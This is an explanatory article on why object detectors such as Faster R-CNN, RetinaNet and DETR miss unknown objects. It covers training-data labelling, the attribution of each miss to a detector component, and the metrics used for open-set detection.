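# Why object detectors miss novel objects, and what their training data has to do with it

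## How object detectors learn what to ignore

An object detector lists the objects it finds in a photograph or video frame. Each entry has a rectangle around part of the image (a bounding box), a class label such as "dog", and a score between 0 and 1 for the detector's confidence in the label. Cars, robots, surveillance cameras and medical software use detectors, often near the start of a longer chain of processing, so later decisions don't take into account an object the detector missed.

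An object detector learns from a large collection of images in which people have drawn a box around each object that belongs to a fixed list of classes and left everything else unmarked. A training algorithm adjusts the detector's parameters until its boxes resemble the human ones. As a result, objects outside the list count as background. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a detector whose only classes are "person" and "dog", which should output nothing for a tree, a fence or a frisbee.

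Detectors often miss unknown or novel objects, which are objects of types they were not trained to detect. The training data is a likely cause, but the detector's design also affects which objects it misses, and the two influences are hard to separate.

### From pixels to boxes

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced a detector that still serves as the standard example. It is old for this field, but *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) describes it as a leading choice for autonomous driving, medical imaging and video surveillance. Most detectors of its generation follow the same sequence of steps.

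A neural network called the backbone first turns the pixels into a feature map, a coarse grid in which each cell holds a list of numbers describing the patch of image around it. The backbone doesn't locate or name objects itself. Developers usually start with one already trained to classify whole images.

The detector then selects regions to examine. It places nine anchor boxes, in three sizes and three shapes, at every position on the grid. A typical map has about 2,400 positions, and therefore about 21,600 anchors. A small network, the region proposal network, gives each anchor an objectness score (how likely the region is to contain any object, regardless of class) and shifts the anchor's edges to fit better. The highest-scoring regions become proposals. For an image of 640 by 480 pixels, Miller and colleagues count 1,000 proposals in Faster R-CNN. One-stage detectors, such as RetinaNet,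 skip this filter and treat every anchor as a proposal, so RetinaNet has 163,206 proposals at the same image size.

Next, a classifier gives each proposal one score for each of the K classes on the list and one for background, so a detector with 80 classes chooses among 81 answers. A second component, the regressor, refines the box. If the score for any listed class exceeds a threshold, the proposal becomes a detection; otherwise, it is left out of the output. The user chooses the threshold. Miller and colleagues set it at 0.3, and a lower value would let through more objects but also more false alarms.

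By this point, one object usually has several detections. The last step, non-maximum suppression, ranks the detections of each class by score and removes any that overlap heavily with a higher-scoring one.

*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, a detector that needs neither anchors nor duplicate removal. DETR uses a transformer, the type of network best known from language models, to make a fixed number of predictions at once, far more than the number of objects in a typical image. Each prediction starts from a learned vector called an object query. During training, an algorithm pairs every labelled object with exactly one prediction, choosing the pairing with the best overall match in class and position. Every unpaired prediction is trained to output "no object". Because there are so many of these, Carion and colleagues cut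 their weight in the classification part of the training objective by a factor of ten. They note that "no object" plays a similar role to background in older detectors. A prediction that lands on an unlabelled object is also left unpaired and trained to output "no object", so the change of architecture does not by itself remove the dependence on the list of labelled classes.

### Hits, misses and the usual scores

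Researchers decide whether a detector has found an object by comparing its box with the one a person drew. They measure the match by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose a person draws a box 100 pixels square around a dog, and the detector's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so the IoU is 8,000 / 12,000, or about 0.67. If the detector's box were 40 pixels too far to the right, the IoU would be 6,000 / 14,000, or about 0.43.

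The usual threshold is 0.5, so the first box counts as a detection of the dog and the second does not, even though someone glancing at the picture might accept both. A false negative, or miss, is an object for which the detector outputs no box that has the right label and overlaps the object enough.

Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the labelled objects that it finds. If a set of images contains ten labelled dogs and the detector outputs eight "dog" boxes, six of them correct, its precision is 6/8 = 0.75. Its recall is 6/10 = 0.6, because it missed four of the dogs.

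Precision and recall both change with the score threshold. Average precision (AP) covers the whole range of thresholds by measuring the area under the curve of precision against recall, and its best possible value is 1. According to Hugging Face's *Object Detection Leaderboard*, most papers report a version that averages this area over all classes and over ten IoU pass marks, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. A detector with a high AP labels objects correctly and places its boxes tightly.

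Average recall at K (AR@K) measures recall without precision. It keeps only the K best-scoring boxes in each image, computes recall at the same ten pass marks and averages the results. *What makes for effective detection proposals?* (2015) made the case for this kind of averaging. It found that average recall between IoUs of 0.5 and 1 was a good guide to how well a detector would perform with a given set of proposals, provided the number of proposals stayed fixed. Recall at an IoU of 0.5 alone was a poor guide. The number has to stay fixed because adding boxes never lowers recall, and a program that proposed every possible box would find every object.

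All of these scores depend on the labels in the test images as well as on the detector. If nobody drew a box around the wheelbarrow in a test photograph, detecting it counts as a false positive and ignoring it doesn't count as an error. Researchers have therefore had to devise separate metrics for unknown objects.

### Background is whatever nobody labelled

In a detector's training, background is whatever is left over once the labelled objects are accounted for. When Ren and colleagues train their proposal network, an anchor is a positive example if its IoU with some labelled box exceeds 0.7, or if it is the best match available for a labelled box. It is a negative example if its IoU with every labelled box is below 0.3. The remaining anchors are not used in training. Because the rule depends only on overlap with labelled boxes, an unlabelled wheelbarrow is a negative example, just as a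 patch of bare wall is. For each training image the algorithm samples 256 anchors, of which at most half may be positive, so at least half are always negative examples.

The same rule applies to objectness, despite the name. Ren and colleagues define it in a footnote as membership in "a set of object classes" as against background. *Towards Open World Detection* (Bulzan and Cernăzanu-Glăvan, 2025), a survey of the field, calls the proposal network class-agnostic and describes it as a precursor of detectors that find objects of any kind. The network is class-agnostic in that it gives one score where the classifier gives K. But every positive example it learns from is an object on the list, and nothing in its training rewards a high score for an object off the list. It may still generalise, since an unlisted object such as a wheelbarrow shares features like a wheel and handles with many listed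 ones, but whether it does has to be measured.

People choose which classes go on the list. For COCO, the most widely used detection dataset, Lin, Maire and colleagues (*Microsoft COCO*, 2014) combined the classes of an earlier dataset with common words for visible objects, and asked several children aged four to eight to name everything they saw around them. This produced 272 candidates. The researchers voted on these based on how common, useful and distinct from one another they were, and dropped those for which they could not easily collect 5,000 examples. They also excluded what they called "stuff", such as sky and grass, which has no clear boundaries. This left 91 classes, and the detection benchmark in use today has 80. These choices were reasonable, but with other voters or a smaller required number of examples, some of what is now background would have been labeled as objects.

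*LVIS* (Gupta, Dollár and Girshick, 2019) in effect showed how much COCO's category list had left out. Annotators relabelled COCO images, naming new kinds of object until they ran out, which produced a vocabulary of more than 1,000 categories. Things that had served as background in COCO became labelled objects in LVIS.

Five datasets recur in the research on missed objects:

| Dataset | Classes | Images | Labelled objects |
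|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 20 | 11,000 | 27,000 |
| COCO | 80 | 164,000 | 1.2 million |
| Objects365 | 365 | over 600,000 (training) | over 10 million |
| Open Images V4 | 600 | 1.9 million | 15.4 million |
| LVIS | 1,203 | 164,000 (COCO's images) | about 2 million (planned) |

The Open Images figures come from *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018). The Objects365 figures and the LVIS class count come from Bulzan and Cernăzanu-Glăvan.

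The datasets also differ in how thoroughly people labelled the images. In COCO, annotators looked for all 80 classes in every image, so apart from mistakes, a class with no boxes in an image is absent from it. LVIS and Open Images are what Gupta and colleagues call federated datasets, in which annotators checked only some of the images completely for each category. Searching 164,000 images for 1,000 categories would have been far too much work. Testing is still fair because the evaluation judges a detector on a category only in the images where someone checked for it. But a teapot in an LVIS image may be unlabelled because nobody looked for teapots there, and an algorithm that applies the usual rule during training will treat it as background even though "teapot" is one of the dataset's categories.

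### What can happen to an unknown object

A detector trained on COCO, which has no wheelbarrow class, may output no box for a wheelbarrow, or a box with the wrong known label, perhaps "bicycle". It may also output a box labeled "unknown", but only if its designers included that option, as they do in open-world detectors.

An object without a box is a miss. Under the definition above, a wrongly labelled object is also a miss, because no box carries the right label, and the wrong label counts as a false positive too. *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2021) shows a picture of sheep, a class kept out of training, in which Faster R-CNN labels the sheep as cows and a horse with confidences of 90 to 98%. A box marked "unknown" is a success if it overlaps the object well enough.

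For a robot or a car, failing to detect an object is much worse than mislabeling it. A car that brakes for cows will also brake for a sheep it labels as a cow, but if the detector draws no box around the sheep, the rest of the system has nothing to react to. Some studies therefore ignore the label and count any well-placed box as a detection. Their recall figures will be higher than those of studies that also require the correct label, so the two should not be compared directly.

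Whether the unknown object appeared in the training images also matters. A detector might learn from photographs of city streets in which people have labelled cars, cyclists and pedestrians, but not the litter bins that appear in many of them. The litter bins are known unknowns, because the detector has seen many examples of them, all presented as background. A kangaroo, which appears in none of the photographs, is a true unknown (an "unknown unknown" in the 2021 paper). Training has pushed the detector towards rejecting litter bins but has done nothing specific about kangaroos. Miller and colleagues therefore attribute confident misclassifications to true unknowns, which the detector never learned to ignore. One would expect the detector to leave known unknowns without a box more often, although it can also treat a kangaroo as background if the animal resembles the background in the training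 images.

Researchers can create either kind of unknown by holding out classes. Erasing the boxes around sheep but keeping the pictures makes sheep known unknowns, while removing every picture that contains a sheep makes them true unknowns. In the 2021 paper, Miller and colleagues used the second method on 5 of Pascal VOC's 20 classes and 30 of COCO's 80. Removing pictures can also leave too few examples of other classes. For example, removing all the pictures of people would also remove most of the handbags, leaving too few for the detector to learn from. The detector may also still have been trained on sheep if its backbone learned from another collection of images that included them.

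The studies of missed objects vary three properties of the training data. Label completeness is how fully people boxed the objects of the listed classes. Class coverage is how many kinds of object the list includes and how varied they are. Background statistics describe what the unlabelled parts of the images contain, and which scenes and neighbouring objects the labelled objects appear with. Background statistics depend heavily on how the images were found. Lin and colleagues searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for pairs such as "dog + car" because a search for "dog" alone mostly returned large, centred dogs. The pictures from the paired searches typically contained many other kinds of object as well.

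Experimenters can rarely change one of these properties without changing the others. Replacing COCO's labels with LVIS's keeps the same images and adds over a thousand classes, but it also means that fewer objects are treated as background and that many images are incompletely labelled. If a detector then misses fewer unknown objects, the improvement might come from the added classes or from having fewer objects treated as background.

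## Which part of the detector loses a missed object

A detector can lose an object at any step between the feature map and the final list of boxes, and the step gives a clue to the cause. If no proposal covered the object, the proposal network may have learned to score such objects as background. If a well-placed box reached the classifier and got no label, the classifier is the component to examine. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller and colleagues, 2022) uses the detector's intermediate boxes and scores to identify which component failed on each missed object. *Why Object Detectors Fail* (Miller, Goode and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to a wider range of test images. Both studies use Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet.

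### Five ways to miss an object

The method works for detectors that start from anchor boxes. It needs the object's labelled box and class, the proposals, the refined boxes that the regressor makes from them, and the classifier's scores. A box fits the object if their IoU is at least 0.5, and a class score counts if it is at least 0.3. The algorithm assigns each miss to one of five false negative mechanisms, using the first row of this table that applies:

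| What the algorithm finds | Mechanism |
|---|---|
| A refined box fits, and its score for the right class is at least 0.3 | Classifier calibration |
| A refined box fits, and its score for a wrong listed class is at least 0.3 | Interclass classification |
| A refined box fits, but no listed class reaches 0.3 | Background classification |
| No refined box fits, but a proposal did | Regressor |
| No refined box fits, and no proposal did either | Proposal process |

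In a classifier calibration miss, non-maximum suppression deletes a correct box as a duplicate because a badly placed box nearby scored higher. Miller and colleagues attribute the miss to the classifier, which should have scored the correct box higher.

Faster R-CNN can miss an object at the proposal stage either because no anchor fits it, even after adjustment, or because an anchor fits but its objectness score is too low to make the list of proposals. RetinaNet keeps every anchor, so it can miss an object at this stage only if no anchor fits.

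Suppose a photograph contains a sheep, a person has drawn a box 100 pixels square around it, and the detector outputs nothing there. Proposal A is the same size as the human box but 20 pixels too far to the right (IoU 0.67). Proposal B is also the same size but 40 pixels too far to the right (IoU 0.43). The regressor moves A 10 pixels left, which raises its IoU to 9,000 / 11,000, or about 0.82, and leaves B where it was. The classifier scores A at 0.22 for "sheep", 0.11 for "dog" and 0.60 for background, and scores B no higher than A for any listed class. Refined box A fits the sheep, so the proposal network and the regressor worked. No listed class reaches 0.3, so this is a background classification miss.

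Small changes to the numbers produce the other four results:

- If A scored 0.35 for "dog", the miss would count as interclass classification.
- If A scored 0.45 for "sheep" and B scored 0.60, both would become detections. The two boxes have an IoU of 7,000 / 13,000, or about 0.54, with each other, which is enough for non-maximum suppression to keep B and delete A. The only remaining box fits the sheep badly, so this is a classifier calibration miss.
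- If the regressor had moved A to 40 pixels from the human box, no refined box would fit although a proposal had. The regressor would be responsible.
- If the proposal network had kept B and dropped A, the miss would belong to the proposal process.

Some of the results follow from how the algorithm assigns each miss to a component, which depends on the furthest point that any fitting box reached. If even one good box gets past the earlier components, the miss is not assigned to them. A detector that keeps more boxes, as RetinaNet does, will therefore tend to have more of its misses assigned to the classifier.

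The background classification category also includes misses that don't fit any other category. A box that scores 0.29 for "sheep" and 0.28 for "dog" is counted there, even though the classifier was mostly undecided between two animals. Lowering the score threshold to 0.2 would turn that miss into a detection.

The five mechanisms don't include the backbone, so if the feature map no longer contains the sheep's outline, the algorithm will attribute the miss to a later component, most likely the classifier.

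### Sorting errors from the output alone

An older method needs only the detector's output and the labels. Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, sort errors into six types:

- **Classification:** a box overlaps an object with an IoU of at least 0.5 but has the wrong label.
- **Localisation:** a box has the right label but an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5.
- **Both:** a box has the wrong label and an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5.
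- **Duplicate:** a box fits an object that a higher-scoring box has already claimed.
- **Background:** a box has an IoU below 0.1 with every labelled object.
- **Missed:** an object has no correct detection, and no classification or localisation error accounts for it.

TIDE's background error is a false alarm in a region with no labelled object. It is nearly the opposite of a background classification miss, in which the detector fails to report a labelled object.

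Bolya and colleagues compare the error types by correcting all the errors of one type, measuring how much AP rises, and undoing the correction before correcting the next. They show that correcting the types cumulatively, as COCO's own analysis tool does, exaggerates the effect of whichever type is corrected last. Mask R-CNN, an extension of Faster R-CNN that also outlines objects, has an AP of 61.7 out of 100 on COCO at an IoU of 0.5. Correcting missed objects adds 7.0 points, localisation errors 6.2, background errors 4.1 and classification errors 3.3.

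TIDE can compare detectors whose inner workings are unavailable or very different, but it can't identify which component failed. In the sheep example, the detector outputs nothing near the sheep whether the classifier rejected box A or the proposal network dropped it, so TIDE counts both as "missed". In the classifier calibration case, the output contains a "sheep" box with an IoU of 0.43, which TIDE counts as a localisation error even though the regressor had produced a box with an IoU of 0.82.

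When Miller and colleagues applied both methods to the same misses on COCO, TIDE classed 41.6% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 39.5% of RetinaNet's as localisation errors, with or without a wrong label. The regressor caused only 2.5% and 0.1% of the misses, respectively. Most of the apparent localisation errors came from the classifier, so a developer who relied on TIDE might try to improve the wrong component.

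TIDE's results suggest that many false alarms on Pascal VOC and COCO are correct detections of objects that nobody boxed. Bolya and colleagues compared four datasets and found that background errors were less important where the labelling was denser. These errors dominated on Pascal VOC, mattered less on COCO and almost vanished on LVIS and on Cityscapes, a densely labelled collection of street scenes. The LVIS result is weaker evidence, because the LVIS evaluation ignores most false positives.

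A direct check supports the suggestion. Of the 100 most confident background errors that Mask R-CNN made on COCO, 50 came from faulty or debatable labels, such as doughnuts without boxes. If annotators also overlooked doughnuts in the training images, the usual training rule labelled them as background.

### How many objects the detectors missed

Every result below, except those on the underground images, comes from detectors trained on COCO. The test images contain only objects from COCO's classes.

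| Test images | Labelled objects | Missed by Faster R-CNN | Missed by RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 36,335 | 28.8% | 32.7% |
| Pascal VOC | 40,138 | 11.5% | 12.1% |
| ExDark (poor light) | 23,710 | 28.5% | 30.3% |
| COD10K (camouflaged animals and people) | 1,124 | 37.5% | 38.5% |
| iCubWorld (objects turned by hand in front of a robot) | 2,400 | 37.5% | 48.5% |
| ObjectNet (odd angles and places) | 2,777 | 52.7% | 45.4% |
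| Underground robot images | 5,428 | 17.2% | 16.5% |

The underground images come from robots that a team from CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, entered in a US competition to search tunnels and caves. The detectors had to find nine kinds of target, including survivors, backpacks, ropes and fire extinguishers. For this test, Miller and colleagues trained both detectors on about 28,000 of the team's images.

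On COCO, classifying objects as background accounted for 58.2% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 77.9% of RetinaNet's. Given their miss rates, Faster R-CNN lost about one in six labelled objects this way, and RetinaNet about one in four. All three classifier mechanisms together accounted for 77.5% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 94% of RetinaNet's.

The difference between the detectors comes partly from how misses are categorized. Faster R-CNN can reject an object as background at two stages, first in the proposal network and then in the classifier, while RetinaNet can do so only in the classifier. Proposal process misses were 20.0% of Faster R-CNN's total and 5.9% of RetinaNet's. Adding background classification misses brings the shares to 78.2% and 83.8%, which are much closer. The sum is only a rough measure of objects rejected as background, since some proposal process misses happen because no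 box fits.

In *Why Object Detectors Fail*, Miller and colleagues found that background classification caused more misses than any other mechanism on every test set except ObjectNet. It was especially common on COD10K, where the animals blend into their surroundings. ObjectNet pictures usually show one prominent object, which is hard to mistake for background, but its unusual position or angle may make it look like something else.

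iCubWorld produced mostly interclass classification misses. Their share was 44.2 percentage points higher than on COCO for Faster R-CNN and 54.6 points higher for RetinaNet, or roughly 56% and 64% of all misses. The test covered only books, bottles and cups, which a person rotated in front of a humanoid robot. Miller and colleagues infer that COCO has too few pictures of these objects from such angles for the classifier to learn to tell them apart. That is a claim about training data, and a plausible one, but they did not test it by adding such pictures and retraining.

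In the underground images, background classification accounted for 82.8% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 94.6% of RetinaNet's. Both detectors missed fewer objects overall than on COCO, and they lost a smaller share of all objects to background classification: about 14% against 17% for Faster R-CNN, and 16% against 25% for RetinaNet. The high percentages are therefore not evidence that tunnels make objects look more like background. Background classification made up a larger share of the misses because losses from the other mechanisms fell even more. With nine fairly distinct targets instead of 80 classes, for example, the classifier had fewer chances to choose a wrong label.

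### Size, class and backbone

Small objects were the most likely to be lost in the proposal process or by the regressor. A small object is hard for the proposal network to distinguish from its surroundings, and there may be no anchor of the right size. Miller and colleagues use this to explain why COCO, which has many small objects, produced more misses in the proposal process than the other test sets.

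Larger objects were more often interclass classification misses. The suggested reason is that a large box tends to contain other objects. A box around a dining table also covers chairs, bowls and cups, and the classifier may respond to those. Object size may also explain the iCubWorld result, since an object that someone holds up to a robot probably fills much of the picture. A test would have to vary object size and viewing angle separately to show which matters more.

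The type of miss also depended on the object's class, and the two detectors sometimes missed the same class in different ways. Most of the benches Faster R-CNN missed on COCO were proposal process misses. The sheep it missed were mainly interclass classification misses, while most of the sheep RetinaNet missed were background classification misses. Both detectors were trained on the same labelled sheep and tested on the same images, so the detectors' designs, and not only the training data, must have affected the type of miss.

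Faster R-CNN missed boats, bottles and chairs through a similar mix of mechanisms across test sets. But background classification accounted for a larger share of both detectors' missed buses on Pascal VOC than on COCO or ExDark. Miller and colleagues have no explanation for this difference and suggest it may point to an unrecognised bias in the images.

Their explanations for the broader patterns are also tentative. In the earlier paper, Miller and colleagues note that ExDark's mix of mechanisms resembles COCO's and suggest this is because both collections came from the internet. In the later one, they find that ExDark resembles Pascal VOC and suggest this is because the two share many classes. Either explanation could be right, but they chose both after seeing the results.

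Changing the backbone had little effect. Miller and colleagues compared ResNet-50, the deeper ResNet-101 and a related network called ResNeXt-101. These are the results on COCO, with the five mechanisms as percentages of all misses:

| Detector and backbone | Objects missed | Proposal process | Regressor | Background classification | Classifier calibration | Interclass classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
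| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 30.0% | 20.0 | 2.5 | 58.2 | 7.1 | 12.2 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 28.2% | 19.3 | 2.4 | 59.0 | 7.4 | 11.9 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNeXt-101 | 27.6% | 20.1 | 2.8 | 58.9 | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 32.7% | 5.9 | 0.1 | 77.9 | 6.6 | 9.5 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-101 | 32.2% | 5.8 | 0.1 | 78.5 | 6.9 | 8.7 |
| RetinaNet, ResNeXt-101 | 30.8% | 5.8 | 0.1 | 78.0 | 7.4 | 8.7 |

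The paper gives two miss rates for Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 on COCO, 30.0% in this comparison and 28.8% in its main results, without explaining the difference. The difference is about half the improvement from ResNet-50 to ResNeXt-101, so the small changes in miss rate deserve some caution. The mix of mechanisms is much steadier. The share of misses attributed to background classification changed by less than one percentage point on COCO and by at most 3.8 points on ExDark.

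Miller and colleagues conclude that the mechanisms depend mostly on "the detector architecture or training paradigm". The training data could be part of that paradigm, but all six detectors learned from the same COCO images and labels, so the comparison can't show the effect of the data. The three backbones are also closely related convolutional networks, and a very different backbone might change the pattern.

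### The link to the training data

The subtitle of *Why Object Detectors Fail* refers to "the influence of the dataset", meaning the dataset used for testing. Miller and colleagues trained every detector in the study on COCO and changed only the test images. Miss rates varied widely, from 11.5% to 52.7% for Faster R-CNN, which shows how much the difficulty of the test images matters. The study didn't measure the effect of other training images, more classes or more complete labels. Miller and colleagues accordingly conclude only that developers should understand the properties of the data on which they test a detector.

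In the underground comparison, the training data differed, but so did the test images, the classes and the surroundings, and any of these could cause a different result. Separating their effects would require a detector trained on COCO and another trained on the tunnel images, with each tested on objects in both class lists, such as backpacks and mobile phones.

None of the tests included unknown objects. A wheelbarrow that isn't among the listed classes has no correct class score, so the algorithm could not identify a classifier calibration miss, and a low score for every listed class would be correct given the detector's training. The checks on proposals and refined boxes would still work, and could show whether the detector ever had a box around the wheelbarrow. But the percentages for sheep and buses can't simply be applied to wheelbarrows, because the detector was trained to find sheep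 and buses.

Background classification misses are common enough that the training data is still a plausible cause. Miller and colleagues connect these misses to the imbalance between objects and background in training, where most candidate regions contain no labelled object. The misses could also come from incomplete labels that present some sheep as background, objects that are hard to see, or a score threshold that is too high. Each of these causes would produce a well-placed box with a low score for every listed class, which the algorithm counts as a background classification miss. Telling the causes apart requires changing the training labels while keeping the detector and the test images fixed.

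Background classification failures don't show how reliable the proposal network is. The algorithm uses that category only when a refined box fits the object, and every refined box starts as a proposal. Miller and colleagues' observation that the network worked reliably in all of these failures is therefore true by definition. It would hold even if the network failed on half of all objects, because those failures would be in another category.

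The proposal process share is more informative. It shows that Faster R-CNN had at least one fitting proposal for about 80% of the objects it missed on COCO. But a region can easily be among the 1,000 proposals without a high objectness score, so these figures don't show whether such scores could warn of a miss.

### Transformer detectors

Faster R-CNN dates from 2015 and RetinaNet from 2017, so the percentages above describe older detectors and may not hold for current ones. Miller and colleagues left transformer detectors to future work, and their algorithm doesn't transfer directly to DETR because DETR has no proposals and no duplicate removal. The two mechanisms that involve a wrong or missing label still make sense for DETR, and a third category could cover objects that no predicted box fits. Later studies of DETR use other methods but bear on the same question.

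*Enhancing Your Trained DETRs with Box Refinement* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) appears at first to contradict the finding about the classifier. The researchers took the predictions that best matched the labelled objects and replaced either their boxes or their classes with the correct ones. For DETR, correct boxes raised AP on COCO by 24.8 points, while correct classes raised it by only 3.7. The pattern was similar for two related detectors, and the researchers concluded that localisation was the bottleneck.

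Much of the contrast probably comes from the different metrics. Their AP averages over IoU thresholds up to 0.95, while Miller and colleagues use 0.5 alone. When Bolya and colleagues raised the IoU threshold for Mask R-CNN from 0.5 to 0.9, the gain from correcting localisation errors rose from 6.2 to 55.1 points, and the gain from correcting classification errors fell from 3.3 to 0.2. AP also has no fixed score threshold. A well-placed "sheep" box with a score of 0.1 can still add to AP, but with a score threshold of 0.3 the box is discarded and the sheep is missed. For a robot that only needs to notice an obstacle, the count of misses at an IoU of 0.5 is more relevant.

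Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, explain why low scores and good boxes occur together in DETR. Several predictions often surround the same object, but training pairs only one of them with it. Let *P* be the probability that training pairs a given prediction with the object, and *w* the reduced weight of "no object" in the training objective, usually 0.1. The total score for the listed classes that minimises the expected training error is

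*P* / (*P* + *w*(1 − *P*)).

A prediction with a 50% chance of being paired with an object should score 0.91, and one with a 1% chance should score 0.09. In tests on COCO, the scores of unpaired predictions clustered near zero, although many of their boxes fitted an object well. Park and colleagues suggest that the detector learns to produce good boxes even for these predictions because training penalises a bad box if its prediction is unexpectedly paired.

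If DETR often surrounds an object with well-placed, low-scoring boxes by design, Miller and colleagues' algorithm will often find such boxes and could label most misses as background classification, whatever caused them. A low score may mean either that the detector has low confidence about the object or that another prediction was supposed to report it.

*P* and the best score are both zero for an unlabelled object in a training image. Only experiments can show how far the effect extends to similar objects in new images.

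In *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024), Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues looked for where DETR loses an object. They trained networks to run its stages in reverse and reconstruct the picture from each stage's output. Missed objects, including a bicycle and some potted plants, grew fainter in the reconstructions from the backbone and the encoder (the first half of the transformer). They were gone by the decoder (the second half, which produces the predictions).

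The authors then examined 100 randomly chosen misses on COCO by eye. They saw the object fade in 92, did not see it fade in 2 and could not tell in 6. On this account, an object disappears gradually, and the loss can begin in the backbone, which Miller and colleagues' method rules out. But there is no matching count for detected objects, so we can't tell how much fading is normal. A network trained to minimise the average error over a whole image also gains little by reproducing small objects, which detectors miss most.

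Some of the objects that vanished, including bollards in a street and a photo frame on a wall, were not on COCO's list. Rathjens and colleagues also retrained DETR on a different dataset, ImageNet, to name the main subject of a picture. The retrained model's reconstructions still became simpler from stage to stage, which they attribute to the architecture, mainly the convolutional backbone. But this model dropped people by the decoder stage, because they were irrelevant to the new task. The evidence is a handful of pictures, and the task changed along with the dataset, but it suggests that the architecture determines how much detail DETR discards, while the training determines which objects are lost.

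## How misses on unknown objects are counted

Standard benchmarks have boxes only for objects in the listed classes, so researchers count missed unknown objects, such as wheelbarrows, with open-set benchmarks, which add labelled objects from outside the detector's list. The first open-set benchmarks were designed mainly to measure a different error, in which a detector gives an unknown object the name of a known one, and their metrics are still in use.

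### Counting wrong names

*The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (Dhamija, Günther and colleagues, 2020) proposed the first open-set protocol for object detectors. In one of its examples, a Faster R-CNN trained on Pascal VOC's 20 classes, which don't include elephants, labels elephants as a cow and a horse with confidences of 0.96 and 0.93. The standard VOC and COCO evaluations count such boxes as false positives but don't separate them from false alarms on grass or bare walls.

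Dhamija and colleagues assumed that a detector should find the listed objects and ignore everything else. By that standard, a detector that outputs nothing for an unlisted elephant is correct. This standard is reasonable for software that counts cows, but less so for software in a car.

Miller and colleagues (2021) objected that earlier protocols mixed known unknowns with true unknowns. Their protocol removes every training picture that contains a held-out class, then tests the detector on two sets of pictures. One set has no held-out classes and measures ordinary performance, and the other includes them. Only the held-out classes are guaranteed to be true unknowns, since other objects that nobody labelled remain in the background of the training pictures. The protocol also counts only false positives, so it records no error when the detector draws no box around a held-out sheep.

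Two scores came out of this work. The absolute open-set error is the number of boxes that fall on unknown objects but carry the label of a known class. It comes from Miller, Nicholson and colleagues (2017), in *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions*. Wilderness impact, introduced by Dhamija and colleagues, measures how much precision drops when unknown objects are present:

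WI = *P*<sub>known</sub> / *P*<sub>all</sub> − 1.

Here *P*<sub>known</sub> is the detector's precision on known objects alone, and *P*<sub>all</sub> is its precision when wrongly named unknown objects also count as false positives. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021), which set the pattern for many later benchmarks, measures both at the score threshold where the detector finds 80% of the known objects.

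If the detector has *TP* true positives and *FP* false positives on the known objects, and gives *A* unknown objects a known name, then *P*<sub>known</sub> = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*) and *P*<sub>all</sub> = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP* + *A*). Dividing the first by the second and subtracting 1 leaves

WI = *A* / (*TP* + *FP*).

Both scores therefore depend on the same count of wrong names, and both are zero if there are none.

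Unknown recall is the share of labelled unknown objects that the detector marks with a well-placed "unknown" box. *Open World DETR* (2022) gives no unknown recall for ordinary detectors such as Faster R-CNN because they have no "unknown" label. Unknown recall is now a standard score for detectors that have this label, and *Detecting Unknown Objects via Energy-based Separation for Open World Object Detection* (2026) uses it as the main score for unknown classes.

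### Three detectors and ten wheelbarrows

Suppose a small test set contains 20 dogs and people, which three detectors have learned to find, and 10 wheelbarrows, which they have not. Each detector finds 16 of the dogs and people and raises 4 false alarms on empty ground, so each has a precision of 16/20 = 0.80 on known objects. They differ only in what they do with the wheelbarrows:

- Detector A outputs nothing for any of them.
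- Detector B draws a good box around 8, and labels 5 of these "dog" and 3 "unknown".
- Detector C has no "unknown" label. It draws the same 8 boxes and labels them all "dog".

| Detector | Wheelbarrows with a good box | Absolute open-set error | Wilderness impact | Unknown recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 8 of 10 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| C | 8 of 10 | 8 | 0.40 | 0 |

For detector B, the five wrong names lower precision from 0.80 to 16/25 = 0.64, which gives 0.80 / 0.64 − 1 = 0.25. Detector A has perfect scores on the first two measures although it missed every wheelbarrow. Its unknown recall of zero reflects those misses, but detector C also scores zero, even though a robot using C would stop for eight of the wheelbarrows and a robot using A would hit all ten.

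*Revisiting Open World Object Detection* (Zhao, Qiao and colleagues, 2022) proposed two scores that separate these cases. Unknown detection recall counts every well-placed box on an unknown object, whatever its label, which gives 0 for A and 0.8 for both B and C. Unknown detection precision is the share of those boxes marked "unknown", which is 3/8 for B and 0 for C. Unknown detection recall is the better measure of whether a detector found an object at all.

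The same ambiguity affects published results. *Towards Open World Object Detection* introduced ORE, a detector that can label objects "unknown", and compared it with Faster R-CNN. Absolute open-set error was 13,396 for Faster R-CNN and 8,234 for ORE, while wilderness impact was 0.070 for Faster R-CNN and 0.022 for ORE. ORE may have correctly marked more objects as unknown, or it may have output fewer boxes on them, and neither score shows which.

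The absolute open-set error can also get worse when a detector finds more objects. When Miller, Nicholson and colleagues combined 42 slightly different runs of a detector on each image, recall on known objects rose from 16.5% to 27.8%, but the open-set error also rose, from 18,331 to 32,034.

The number of open-set errors also depends on the confidence threshold. Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2022), in *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection*, checked the public code and found that the published errors include every box with a confidence of at least 0.05. A detector that uses a threshold such as 0.3 would discard many of those boxes. Hosoya and colleagues also found that the ranking of detectors on both scores changed with the threshold.

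### Unknown objects missing from the test labels

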